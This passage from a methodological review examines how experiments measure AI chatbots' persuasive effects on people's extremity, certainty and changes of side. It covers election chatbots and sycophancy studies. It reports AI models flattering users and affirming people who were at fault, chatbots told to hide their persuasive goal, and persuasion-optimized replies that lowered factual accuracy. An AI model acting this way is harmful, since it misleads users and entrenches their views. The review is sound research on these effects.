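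More detailed responses made people shift further and switch more often, but the effect of confidence was less uniform. The average shift was 10.6 points after low-confidence responses, 15.6 after medium-confidence ones and 13.2 after high-confidence ones, and both increases over low confidence were statistically significant. Medium confidence also roughly doubled the odds of a switch compared with low confidence, but high confidence had no significant effect on switching. Wu and colleagues conclude that a very assertive tone can strengthen or weaken beliefs but is less likely to overturn them.

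That is plausible, since an assertive answer might reassure people who agree with it and irritate those who don't. But the study did not directly test whether high confidence affected shifts more than switches. A yes-or-no outcome also uses less of the information in the ratings, so effects on it are harder to detect. With about 2,400 responses at each confidence level, high confidence could have caused two extra switches per hundred responses without the difference reaching statistical significance. A switch often moved the rating by about 50 points, so two extra per hundred would account for about 1 point of the 2.6-point difference in average shift.

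### Whether one slider can separate position from certainty

Wu and colleagues interpret distance from the midpoint as the strength of a belief, and also describe it as conviction or certainty. This works for factual claims but not for opinions. Someone who rates a policy 60 may be certain of a moderate view, or may think the policy is excellent but move towards the middle because she doubts her own judgement. Researchers cannot calculate both extremity and certainty from that single rating.

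Researchers can measure certainty indirectly by asking a person for the lowest and highest ratings she would consider reasonable. The middle of that range indicates her position, and its width shows how unsure she is.

People's own view of how extreme their attitudes are also differs from how extreme their ratings are. In the master's thesis *A Subjective Measure of Attitude Extremity*, Fowlie (2020) calculated extremity from people's ratings and asked them how extreme they thought their attitudes were. The two measures correlated only modestly and had opposite effects on resistance to persuasion.

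Ratings also depend on how people use the labels. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed Americans the same small declines in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. The question mentioned either President Obama or the Republican Congress. On a 0–100 scale, people rated identical figures 5 to 10 points lower when the question mentioned the opposing party. Many AI persuasion effects are no larger than this, so a chatbot that brings up the parties could change how people describe a fact without changing what they believe about it.

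### Whether people can report how certain they are

If certainty reflects how firmly people hold an attitude, people who report more certainty should be less swayed by changes in question wording. Many survey researchers assumed this. Krosnick and Schuman tested it in 27 experiments in US telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. Half of the respondents heard one version of a question and half heard another. Interviewers then asked how certain people were of their attitude, how strongly they felt or how important the issue was to them.

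Changes in how a question was asked affected "stronger" attitudes less in 15 of 31 comparisons and more in the other 16. The only consistent difference was that people with weak feelings, or for whom the issue was unimportant, were more likely to choose a middle option when interviewers offered one. In the first abortion experiment, interviewers asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion, either before or after a question about a serious defect in the baby. The order changed the answers of very certain people by 10.1 percentage points and those of people who found the issue difficult by 28.1. In three repetitions, the gap between these groups was small, and in one of them it was reversed.

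Certainty did a little better than the other two measures. As expected, less certain people showed larger wording effects in 6 of 9 comparisons, and the average difference across all nine was 2.8 percentage points (p = .36). The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 9 points for that difference. The average wording effect in these comparisons was about 16 points, so certainty could still reduce wording effects by half.

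Krosnick and Schuman concede that such questions are "only moderately reliable", but they don't think this explains the result, because unreliability should weaken the expected pattern, not make it inconsistent. They also cite studies in which similar questions predicted whether attitudes would last, resist persuasion and affect behaviour. They suspect that wording effects mostly have other causes, such as people remembering the last option best. A follow-up, *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?* (Bassili and Krosnick, 2000), added extremity and response time, and again found no attribute that consistently predicted who would be affected. Self-reported certainty therefore seems to help predict resistance to arguments, but researchers shouldn't treat it as a general measure of how stable someone's answers are.

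Researchers can also observe how people answer instead of asking them about their attitudes. Psychologists call such measures "operative". The most common is response time, on the assumption that people retrieve a strong attitude quickly. For another, people rate the good and bad sides of something separately, and researchers calculate their ambivalence from the two ratings. Koriat and Adiv (2011) count both certainty and response speed among the best predictors of whether an attitude will be stable.

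Operative measures can't simply replace self-reports, though. Miller and Peterson (2004), in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*, review a study by Holbrook and Krosnick that used both kinds of measure for knowledge, ambivalence and accessibility. The two measures of each attribute hardly correlated, and they predicted different outcomes. Someone may feel well informed about a policy but be able to list few facts about it. According to Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different Styles, Different Times*, response times also partly reflect people's habits with rating scales, such as a preference for the end points. In an AI experiment, people who have just discussed a topic for ten minutes will probably also answer faster, whether or not their attitude has become stronger.

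### Whether the experiment itself changes the answers

Participants who guess what the researchers hope to find may adjust their answers to help. These "demand effects" are an obvious worry when people rate an issue, talk to a chatbot about it and then rate it again.

Studies of ordinary survey experiments have found little sign that participants change their answers to suit the researchers. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experiments with over 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected. This did not alter the effects, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis did not consistently alter them. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, suggest telling one group that the researchers hope for high answers and another that they hope for low ones. The two groups'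 answers then give plausible upper and lower limits for what people would have answered without such pressure. A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the problem is limited and that good design usually solves it.

The blog post *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) raises another possible explanation, that participants don't read closely enough to notice what researchers want. If so, the reassurance may not extend to AI experiments, in which people spend several minutes writing to a chatbot and can easily tell what it is arguing for.

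In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 1,500 UK participants each discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who received no disclosure, but by only 6.3 points among those who first read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive goal. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the demand explanation, because if participants mainly wanted to please, telling them the chatbot's goal should have increased the shift. But people who learn that a chatbot is hiding its purpose may also think they are supposed to resist it, so demand could have reduced the shift.

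Asking people for a rating beforehand may itself affect their later rating, because they might want to seem consistent. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this by randomly varying whether people answered once or twice, using 13,163 US adults and six well-known political experiments. Answering twice reduced the estimated effects by 20% on average (confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%), but roughly halved the standard errors.

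Whether asking for a first rating improves the estimate depends on the size of the study. Suppose the true effect is 10 points and a design with one rating has a standard error of 3. With two ratings, the expected estimate is 8 and the standard error is 1.5, which gives a typical error of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, slightly better than 3. With nine times as many participants, the standard errors fall to 1 and 0.5, but the bias of 2 points remains, so the typical error is 1 with one rating and 2.1 with two. Very large AI experiments might therefore estimate the average effect better without a first rating, but researchers could no longer tell who changed sides. It is also unclear whether the 20% reduction applies to long conversations, since Jordan and colleagues used brief texts and changes of wording.

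People are not very good at noticing changes in their own views. In three of these experiments, Jordan and colleagues asked participants whether their view had changed since the earlier question. Half of those whose answer had changed said their view had stayed about the same. Some had probably changed their minds without realising it, while others may have held the same view but picked a different number. Asking people whether the AI changed their mind is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their attitudes twice.

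### What a claim of independent movement requires

Suppose researchers want to show that a flattering chatbot makes people more certain but not more extreme. They need to measure both outcomes in the same experiment, with separate questions, and test whether the effect on certainty is larger than the effect on extremity. Finding that one effect is statistically significant and the other is not doesn't show that the effects differ.

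Andrew Gelman's *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) illustrates that a statistically significant result and a nonsignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. A p-value of 0.005 looks like strong evidence and one of 0.2 like none, but they correspond to estimates of 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors, which are only 1.5 apart. If the estimates are independent and equally precise, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large as that of either estimate. The difference is therefore about 1.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.28.

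In an AI experiment, both outcomes usually come from the same people, so their errors are correlated. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two effects and r is the correlation between the estimates, then:

standard error of the difference = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

Suppose a chatbot raises certainty by 0.20 standard deviations and extremity by 0.09, each with a standard error of 0.07. The first effect is significant (p = .004) and the second isn't (p = .20). If the two measures have a correlation of 0.3, the difference of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.083 and a p-value of about 0.18. The researchers could say that certainty rose, but not that it rose more than extremity. Even if the difference were significant, they would need to check whether the scales differ in reliability or have ceilings, since either could shrink one of the effects.

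To claim that extremity did not change, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the 90% confidence interval falls entirely between that value and its negative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran this test on a label that told participants they were talking to an AI. They had set the limits at ±3.7 points. The label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with an interval of −1.97 to 2.08, so they could reasonably conclude that it made no meaningful difference. Researchers also need to justify the limits, because almost any result counts as equivalent if the limits are wide enough.

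In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated how much they liked a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgements and a control chatbot. The difference was not significant (p = .119), and the paper concludes, without such a test, that the two "did not differ" in likability. But the study had only 53 participants, and the reported statistics are compatible with a difference of almost half a standard deviation.

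A check can miss even a problem that researchers have deliberately added to the data. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, used data from an experiment in which everyone answered two versions of a question, with an estimated effect of 0.28 points on a three-point scale. A standard test found no sign that the first version had influenced answers to the second. They then simulated such an influence by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen the versions in one order, and the test still did not detect it.

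The exam experiments by Tormala and Petty also fall short of this standard, because a non-significant difference in attitudes doesn't show that attitudes stayed the same. In the first experiment, though, the gap between the effects on certainty and attitudes was large enough that certainty probably did change more.

Effects in opposite directions are easier to interpret. If a chatbot makes people significantly more certain and significantly less extreme, the difference between the two effects must also be significant, and researchers don't need to show that either effect is zero. Random measurement error can't explain the pattern, because it shrinks effects but doesn't reverse them.

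## Experiments in which the AI argues for a position

Researchers who study AI persuasion rarely run comparisons like these. When they instruct a model to argue for a position chosen in advance, they usually report only directional shift. This design works well for finding which model is the most persuasive. How much it shows about extremity, certainty and changes of side depends on what else the researchers asked and which averages they published.

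### One score for 707 issues

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 19 models and 707 political positions. They counted 76,977 participants, including repeat visits, from 42,357 different people. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated how strongly they supported a policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" answers and combined all three into one score, where 100 means total agreement with the AI's position.

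The question about consequences measures something closer to a belief than an attitude. Someone might become convinced that a policy would work and still oppose it on principle. If the three questions are averaged with equal weight, a 12-point rise on that question alone would look like a 4-point change in attitude.

On average, talking to the AI moved people 9.4 points towards its position, compared with a control group. Those who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points. The model was also instructed to get users who already agreed to agree "EVEN MORE".

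The published averages don't show how often the model succeeded in this. Participants who initially disagreed shifted by 15.2 points on average, and the overall effect was 9.4 points. If half of the participants disagreed at the start, the others must have moved by 3.6 points on average. If 60% disagreed, the others moved by only 0.7 points. The 15.2-point shift also mixes moderation and conversion in unknown proportions.

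Hackenburg and colleagues could calculate extremity and changes of side from the two ratings they have for each participant. They couldn't calculate changes in certainty, because they asked people how confident they were only before the conversation. At the end, participants saw their two ratings and explained any difference in their own words. Some may have written that they now felt more or less sure, but these comments wouldn't show how certainty changed for every participant.

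In the first of their three studies, the researchers measured attitudes again one month later. Conversations with GPT-4o had moved people by 8.8 points on a set of ten issues, and 3.2 points remained (36%). On a broader set of issues, the effect fell from 9.0 to 3.8 points (42%). A 200-word message by the same model initially moved people by less, 6.1 points, but 3.0 points remained, so the conversation's advantage of almost 3 points had nearly disappeared. These averages could mean that most people kept about a third of their shift, or that about a third of people kept all of it and the rest kept none.

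### Chatbots on opposite sides of an election

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues compared two AI advocates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after the conversation. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki). They also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day.

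| | Gap in preference, in points | Gap in intended votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |
| Poland, runoff | (same question) | Trzaskowski 11.4, Nawrocki 13.3 |

Each gap is the difference between people who talked to one chatbot and people who talked to its rival, so it combines the effects of two chatbots pushing in opposite directions. If each Canadian chatbot moved people by 5 points, the gap would be 10. The 9.4 points in the British experiments is the effect of a single AI relative to no persuasion, so the similar Canadian gap doesn't show that the Canadian chatbots were about as persuasive. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots with the standard instructions. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to use facts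 and evidence, the preference gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland.

The voting figures come closest to showing how many people changed sides, but they are net changes in each candidate's support. If 5% of participants switched to Harris and 2% switched away from her, her support would rise by 3 points. She could also gain from people who had supported neither candidate. About one in ten US participants still chose neither after the conversation.

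The measured effect also depends on which answers are available. In Poland, the same conversations produced a gap of 6.3 points in Nawrocki's first-round vote and 13.3 points in his vote in a runoff against Trzaskowski. Both estimates are imprecise, but a larger gap in the runoff makes sense, because someone who has come to prefer Nawrocki to Trzaskowski may still like a third candidate better and would vote for Nawrocki only once that candidate is out of the race.

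Most of the change in preference came from people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot shifted by 3.9 points. In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee objected that a move from 100 to 98 was not a very meaningful concession and asked for a separate analysis of people who crossed 50. Another noted that about a third of the US effect remained more than a month later.

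Among people who already supported the chatbot's candidate, the main effect was on how likely they said they were to vote. Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot than after talking to the pro-Harris one, and the equivalent gap for Harris supporters was 2.1 points. More than half of the participants had already put their likelihood at 100%. Among the rest, the gaps were 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. The Canadian experiment found no significant overall effect on likelihood of voting, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's supporters reported a higher likelihood.

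None of the main outcomes in the election experiments measured how sure people were of their choice. Likelihood of voting is a poor measure of certainty because someone may be sure which candidate they prefer but doubt that they will vote.

### The same success at the ends and in the middle

Lin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, and its results are more informative about extremity. They divided 501 people into strong opponents, strong supporters and everyone in between. Those with strong views either talked to a chatbot that argued against their position or were in a control group. The rest talked to a chatbot that argued for either a yes vote or a no vote.

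| Initial view | Participants | Comparison | Effect on support for the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | 99 | Chatbot against control | +14.8 points |
| Strong supporters | 209 | Chatbot against control | −5.6 points |
| In between | 193 | Yes chatbot against no chatbot | 22.7 points |

Scientific American pointed out that the ballot measure on psychedelics produced the largest shifts in these experiments, presumably because people had thought much less about that subject than about Donald Trump.

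The published regression coefficients give an expected final rating for any first rating. A strong opponent who began at 10 would finish at about 11 in the control group and 25 after talking to the chatbot, so the chatbot reduced the expected distance from neutral from 39 points to 25. Someone who began at 50, the neutral point, would finish at about 62 after the yes chatbot and 39 after the no chatbot, and so would end up 11 or 12 points from neutral.

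Successful persuasion therefore seems to have made people with strong views less extreme and people in the middle more extreme. The middle group had no control condition, so a few of those 11 or 12 points might be ordinary drift. But drift can't explain the 22.7-point gap, because the two halves of the group differed only in which chatbot they talked to. This pattern would not show in an average over all 501 people.

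The researchers also asked about related policies. Strong opponents of the measure became 17 points more favourable to legalising psychedelics in general and 8 points more favourable to legalising drugs, but their views on cannabis and synthetic drugs did not change significantly. The change evidently extended beyond the measure itself, but it did not amount to a new outlook on drugs.

### Arguing only with people who disagree

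The easiest way to learn something about extremity from a directional shift is to have the AI argue against each participant's starting position. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) did this in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which reports two experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on whether teachers should bring their own social and political views into the classroom (1,819 people).

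Some participants read a single generic message, and others read a message tailored to their characteristics and beliefs. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly. With a fourth group, GPT-4 used motivational interviewing, a therapy technique that encourages people to find their own reasons to change. All four approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points compared with the control groups, and none was clearly more effective than the others. They also increased support for political candidates who held the views GPT-4 had argued for.

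Because nobody started on the AI's side, a shift this small mostly means that people moderated their views, which is how Argyle and colleagues describe the average participant's change. Their averages don't show how many people changed sides. Neither the attitude scale nor the two secondary outcomes, candidate support and respect for opponents, measured certainty. The effects on respect were weaker and inconsistent, so people can move closer to their opponents' position without respecting them more.

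The difference in design also affects comparisons between studies. The figure to compare with Argyle and colleagues' 2.5 to 4 points is the 15.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found among people who initially disagreed with the AI. Their overall figure of 9.4 points includes people who already agreed and had less room to move. Using the 15.2 points makes the gap between the studies considerably larger. Some of the gap may come from the topics, since Argyle and colleagues deliberately picked two of the most divisive issues in the United States, and some from differences in the models and their instructions.

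### Experiments that also measured certainty

*Artificial Influence* reports an experiment with 1,690 Americans who each held at least one belief that was false or unsupported by evidence. Each participant discussed such a belief with ChatGPT for up to five rounds. Some knew they were talking to ChatGPT, while others thought they were talking to an expert or to another survey participant who disagreed with them. Participants in all three groups became less certain of the belief, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate alternative.

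Reporting both results is clearly better than reporting only an average shift. A count of reversals alone would miss someone who went from 90% to 60% sure of a false claim, even though that person moved a long way towards the truth.

The 29% probably includes a few people who would have "switched" through regression to the mean alone, because the researchers selected people for holding a false belief. The conspiracy-belief experiments recruit people in a similar way and have the same problem.

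People who thought they were talking to an expert lost more certainty than those who thought they were talking to a fellow participant. The ChatGPT label had no such effect, although the same model wrote the replies in every case. This fits the earlier finding that resisting a message makes people more certain only when the message comes from an expert. People seem to give an expert's arguments more weight, whether or not they can answer them.

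*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), an experiment in Hebrew with 200 participants, measured opinion and confidence with separate questions. People discussed controversial policies with an AI or a human, or read arguments written by one of them. Opinions moved towards the other side's view in every condition, and people also became more confident in most conditions.

This result need not conflict with the fall in certainty in *Artificial Influence*, because the two experiments measured certainty in different things. *Artificial Influence* measured certainty in the belief that the person started with, while the Hebrew experiment measured confidence in whatever opinion the person held when answering. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that a claim is true, and after a conversation is 80% sure that it is false. Her certainty in the original belief has fallen from 80% to 20%, but she is as confident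 in her opinion as before. If she ended up 95% sure that the claim is false, her certainty would have fallen to 5% on the first measure and risen to 95% on the second.

A statement such as "the AI made people less certain" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what they became less certain about. Becoming less certain of a false belief is usually good. A general drop in confidence might be good or bad, depending on whether people were overconfident before.

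It is also hard to tell how much of the extra confidence in the Hebrew experiment came from the arguments and how much from participants repeating their own opinions. Still, the result counts against the assumption that people who shift their position must be uncertain. Many of them may have settled on a new one.

### Changing a belief without changing the attitude

Attitudes usually rest on several beliefs, some of which matter more than others. A preprint on "focal beliefs", posted through the American Political Science Association, tested counterarguments against beliefs that were central or peripheral to people's attitudes. The counterarguments weakened both kinds of belief, but attitudes moved more when the targeted belief was central.

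A simple model shows why. Suppose that a person's attitude is a weighted sum of her beliefs:

change in attitude = weight of the belief × change in the belief

Suppose a woman supports a carbon tax mainly because she thinks it will reduce emissions, a belief with a weight of 0.5. She also thinks the tax will be cheap to administer, a belief with a weight of only 0.1. A chatbot that lowers her rating of either belief by 20 points is equally successful at changing what she believes, but her support for the tax falls by 10 points in the first case and by 2 in the second.

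Researchers who measured only her attitude might conclude that the argument about administration had failed, especially since few experiments can detect a 2-point effect. If they measured only her belief, they might expect a political effect that doesn't occur. Correcting a false claim often does little to change people's opinions of a policy or politician, perhaps partly because the claim was not an important reason for those opinions.

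The same distinction matters when the chatbot chooses its own arguments. Two chatbots could shift an attitude by the same 5 points, one by greatly weakening a minor belief and the other by slightly weakening a major one. They would have very different effects on the person's understanding of the issue, but researchers could not tell them apart by asking only one question about support.

### How well the single measure holds up

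Precision is one argument for measuring directional shift alone, because large experiments can detect very small differences when everyone answers on the same scale. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the AI personal information about users made it 0.43 points more persuasive (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Argyle and colleagues found that tailored messages weren't clearly better, but they only had enough participants to detect differences of 2 points or more, so they could have missed a benefit of 0.43 points.

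Counting votes or changes of side is less efficient than measuring preference on a scale. In the US election experiment, the gap in preference was 6.6 times its standard error. The gaps in votes for Harris and Trump were 4.6 and 3.6 times their standard errors, although they came from the same people and conversations. Lin and colleagues would have needed roughly two to three times as many participants to estimate the voting effects with the same relative precision. A researcher comparing 19 models therefore has good reason to prefer the scale.

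Directional shift also makes results comparable, but mainly within a study. In the British experiments, researchers used the same scale to compare models, instructions and training methods across hundreds of issues. Comparisons between studies can easily mislead, because one effect may be relative to a control group and another relative to a rival chatbot, and one AI may argue with everybody while another argues only with opponents. Researchers could fix much of this by always reporting the effect on people who initially disagreed, relative to a control group.

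Perhaps the best argument for measuring preference is that it is close to what a campaign wants to know. The results of the election experiments partly support this. In all three countries, the gaps in intended votes were broadly similar in size to the gaps in preference. They could have been smaller, since a 10-point shift in preference may change no votes if everyone starts far from the middle. In these samples, enough people were close to a decision for preference to be a reasonable guide to votes. But a campaign that looked only at preference would have missed the effect on turnout in the US, which occurred among people whose preference had little room to move.

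A campaign should also care about certainty, because the other side may easily win back new supporters who are unsure. Much of the average effect disappears by the one-month follow-ups. The researchers didn't ask about certainty after the conversations, so they can't test whether the people who had become sure were the ones who kept their new views.

Directional shift is weakest as evidence about polarization. In the ballot-measure experiment, people with strong views became more moderate and people in the middle became more extreme, and both changes appeared as movement towards the AI's position. Researchers therefore can't predict from an overall directional shift whether such chatbots would leave a population more divided. That would depend on who talks to which chatbot and how many of them already agree with it.

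Directional shift also doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones. A person who moves 10 points after hearing sound evidence gets the same score as one who moves 10 points after hearing something untrue. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims were probably not what made the AI persuasive, because in a separate test, telling a model to make up information produced more false claims but no significant gain in persuasion.

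These limitations become more serious when developers use the measure to train or select what an AI writes. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how persuasive each possible reply would be, then had a chatbot generate at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one with the highest score. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. A reply that wins over an opponent scores no higher than one that hardens a supporter's view if both are predicted to move the rating equally far, and the score does not reflect how sure people are afterwards.

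## Experiments in which the AI agrees with the user

A sycophantic chatbot adopts the user's position instead of arguing for one that researchers chose in advance. It tells supporters of the carbon tax that the tax is a good idea and opponents that it is a bad one. Because the chatbot already agrees with almost everyone, it has few people to convert. If it changes people's views, it will mostly make them more extreme, more certain, or both.

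When an AI agrees with each user, supporters and opponents can move in opposite directions, and their movements cancel out in an ordinary average. The gap between the two sides does show the change. If everyone moves by the same amount, it widens by twice that amount. Certainty can also rise when extremity has little room to, for instance when a chatbot agrees with someone who already rates her support for a tax at 95 out of 100 but is only fairly sure of her view.

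A chatbot can also validate people without agreeing with what they say. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that she thinks she did something wrong. A chatbot that replies "You did what's right for you" contradicts her statement but still approves of her. Measuring whether she moved towards the AI's position would be confusing here, so researchers have to ask how she now sees her own conduct.

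### Validating people's politics

Rathje and colleagues measured extremity and certainty separately in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and how certain they were of that attitude, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and then answered both questions again.

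One group talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to validate and affirm the participant's perspective. Another talked to a disagreeable version, which they had told to question people's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives. A third group used GPT-4o without special instructions, and the control group chatted with it about owning dogs and cats.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points, and Rathje and colleagues report that disagreeable chatbots also lowered certainty. They had predicted that the model without instructions would make people more extreme too, but it had no significant effect on extremity.

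Extremity usually has a shorter scale than certainty, so the larger figure for certainty doesn't mean that flattery affects certainty more. If extremity ran from 0 to 50 here and certainty from 0 to 100, extremity rose by 5.4% of its scale and certainty by 4%.

Most people don't tell their chatbot to affirm everything they say, so the result for the model without instructions matters a great deal for how worried we should be. The non-significant effect may still be real but small, and it could add up over many conversations. Still, the clearest evidence of entrenchment here comes from a chatbot that was instructed to affirm users.

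The second experiment (1,019 people) used GPT-5 and extended the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third (1,183 people, with GPT-5, Claude and Gemini) tested which part of sycophancy has the effect. A sycophantic chatbot typically praises the user's view and supplies facts that support it, so the researchers created sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots that gave facts, and versions of both that only validated or disagreed.

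When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the disagreeable one. When the chatbots gave no facts, the two groups did not differ significantly. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

That is a plausible reading, though a significant difference in one pair and a non-significant one in the other doesn't prove that facts made the difference. The comparison also can't show whether facts made the sycophantic chatbot better at entrenching people's views or the disagreeable one better at moderating them. If the conclusion holds, a chatbot could be warm and still give balanced evidence, and people might enjoy it without becoming more extreme. The danger would be in how the chatbot selects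 evidence, because someone who takes its facts for a fair sample will become more certain than she should be. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyses this problem with a Bayesian model.

People did not seem to notice the selection, since they considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The word "overconfidence" in the paper's title fits this finding better than the rise in certainty, because there is no known correct level of certainty about an issue like gun control.

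### Being in the right

Cheng and colleagues studied how people judge their own behaviour in a conflict, where they have a more personal stake. They first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The community had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but eleven leading AI models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

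In the first two of three further experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants in all three then rated how far they thought they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, take steps to improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table gives the difference in average ratings, on seven-point scales, between the sycophantic and disapproving AI conditions.

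| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The paper describes people as more convinced that they were right, but it uses a single rating from wrong to right, which combines the side a person takes with how strongly she takes it, so it doesn't measure certainty alone. The percentage increases that Cheng and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of each group's average. In the first experiment, the average was about 3.3 after the disapproving reply and 5.3 after the sycophantic one. The midpoint is 4, so on average the first group thought they had been somewhat in the wrong and the second thought they had been somewhat in the right. In the live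 chats, the averages were about 4.2 and 5.2, both on the "right" side.

Neither a warm, human-like tone nor the label significantly changed these judgements. People who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more but were not influenced more by it. The effect was larger among people who saw their adviser as objective, which makes it more worrying that participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues thought flattering chatbots were unbiased.

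A likely explanation is that people had less reason to think about the perspective of the other person in the dispute, because sycophantic replies mentioned it less often. In an exploratory analysis, people also apologised or admitted fault in 75% of their letters to that person after a disapproving reply, but in only 50% after a sycophantic one.

These figures all compare an AI that approved with an AI that disapproved, so they can't show what either did on its own. In the live chats, people's self-ratings averaged 5.2 with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. People who had talked to no AI might have rated themselves at 5.2, in which case the sycophantic chatbot changed nothing and the critical one made people doubt themselves. They could equally have been at 4.2, in which case the whole effect came from sycophancy. The political experiments suggest something in between.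 Rathje and colleagues included a control group, which showed that the sycophantic chatbot contributed 2.68 points of the 4.96-point difference in extremity between the two chatbots.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. That is a fair reason not to use a neutral chatbot as the control, but a control group of participants who wrote about their conflicts and received no reply would have avoided the problem.

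The comparison is still useful to a developer choosing between two styles of reply. The sycophantic model in the live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, and in the imagined disputes the disapproving reply matched the verdict of the Reddit community. The results can therefore help someone decide whether to ask a chatbot or a crowd of strangers about a quarrel, but not whether to ask a chatbot or nobody. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, advice from a sycophantic chatbot can make people less likely to apologise. Many readers will take this to mean less likely than if they had asked for no advice.

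### A flattering adviser that drew choices together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* includes a group that made its decisions without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 Americans each complete ten tasks from a set of 30 that economists commonly study, such as dividing $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, sharing money with a stranger, or forecasting a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for instance towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".

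For about a third of the tasks, participants then made their decision without using a chatbot. For another third, they first spent about three minutes with a baseline chatbot, whose instructions imitated the style of products like ChatGPT. For the rest, the chatbot had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards.

The baseline chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning, and it agreed with and flattered users in all 30 tasks. With the extra instruction, the supporting share rose to 77%. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and about two thirds of them were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot.

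Their main outcome is the gap in choices between people who first leaned in opposite directions:

choice gap = average choice of those who leaned up − average choice of those who leaned down

People lean "up" if they favor the higher answer, such as sending more money, and "down" if they favor the lower one. The researchers call the gap between the two groups' choices polarization, and measure the AI's effect as the gap after a chat minus the gap without one. In the control condition the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The baseline chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.11 and raised those of people leaning down by 0.10, so the gap shrank by 0.22, or about a fifth.

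This is quite different from individual extremity. For example, twenty people might each have $3 to share with a stranger, which puts the midpoint at $1.50. Ten lean towards generosity and ten towards keeping the money.

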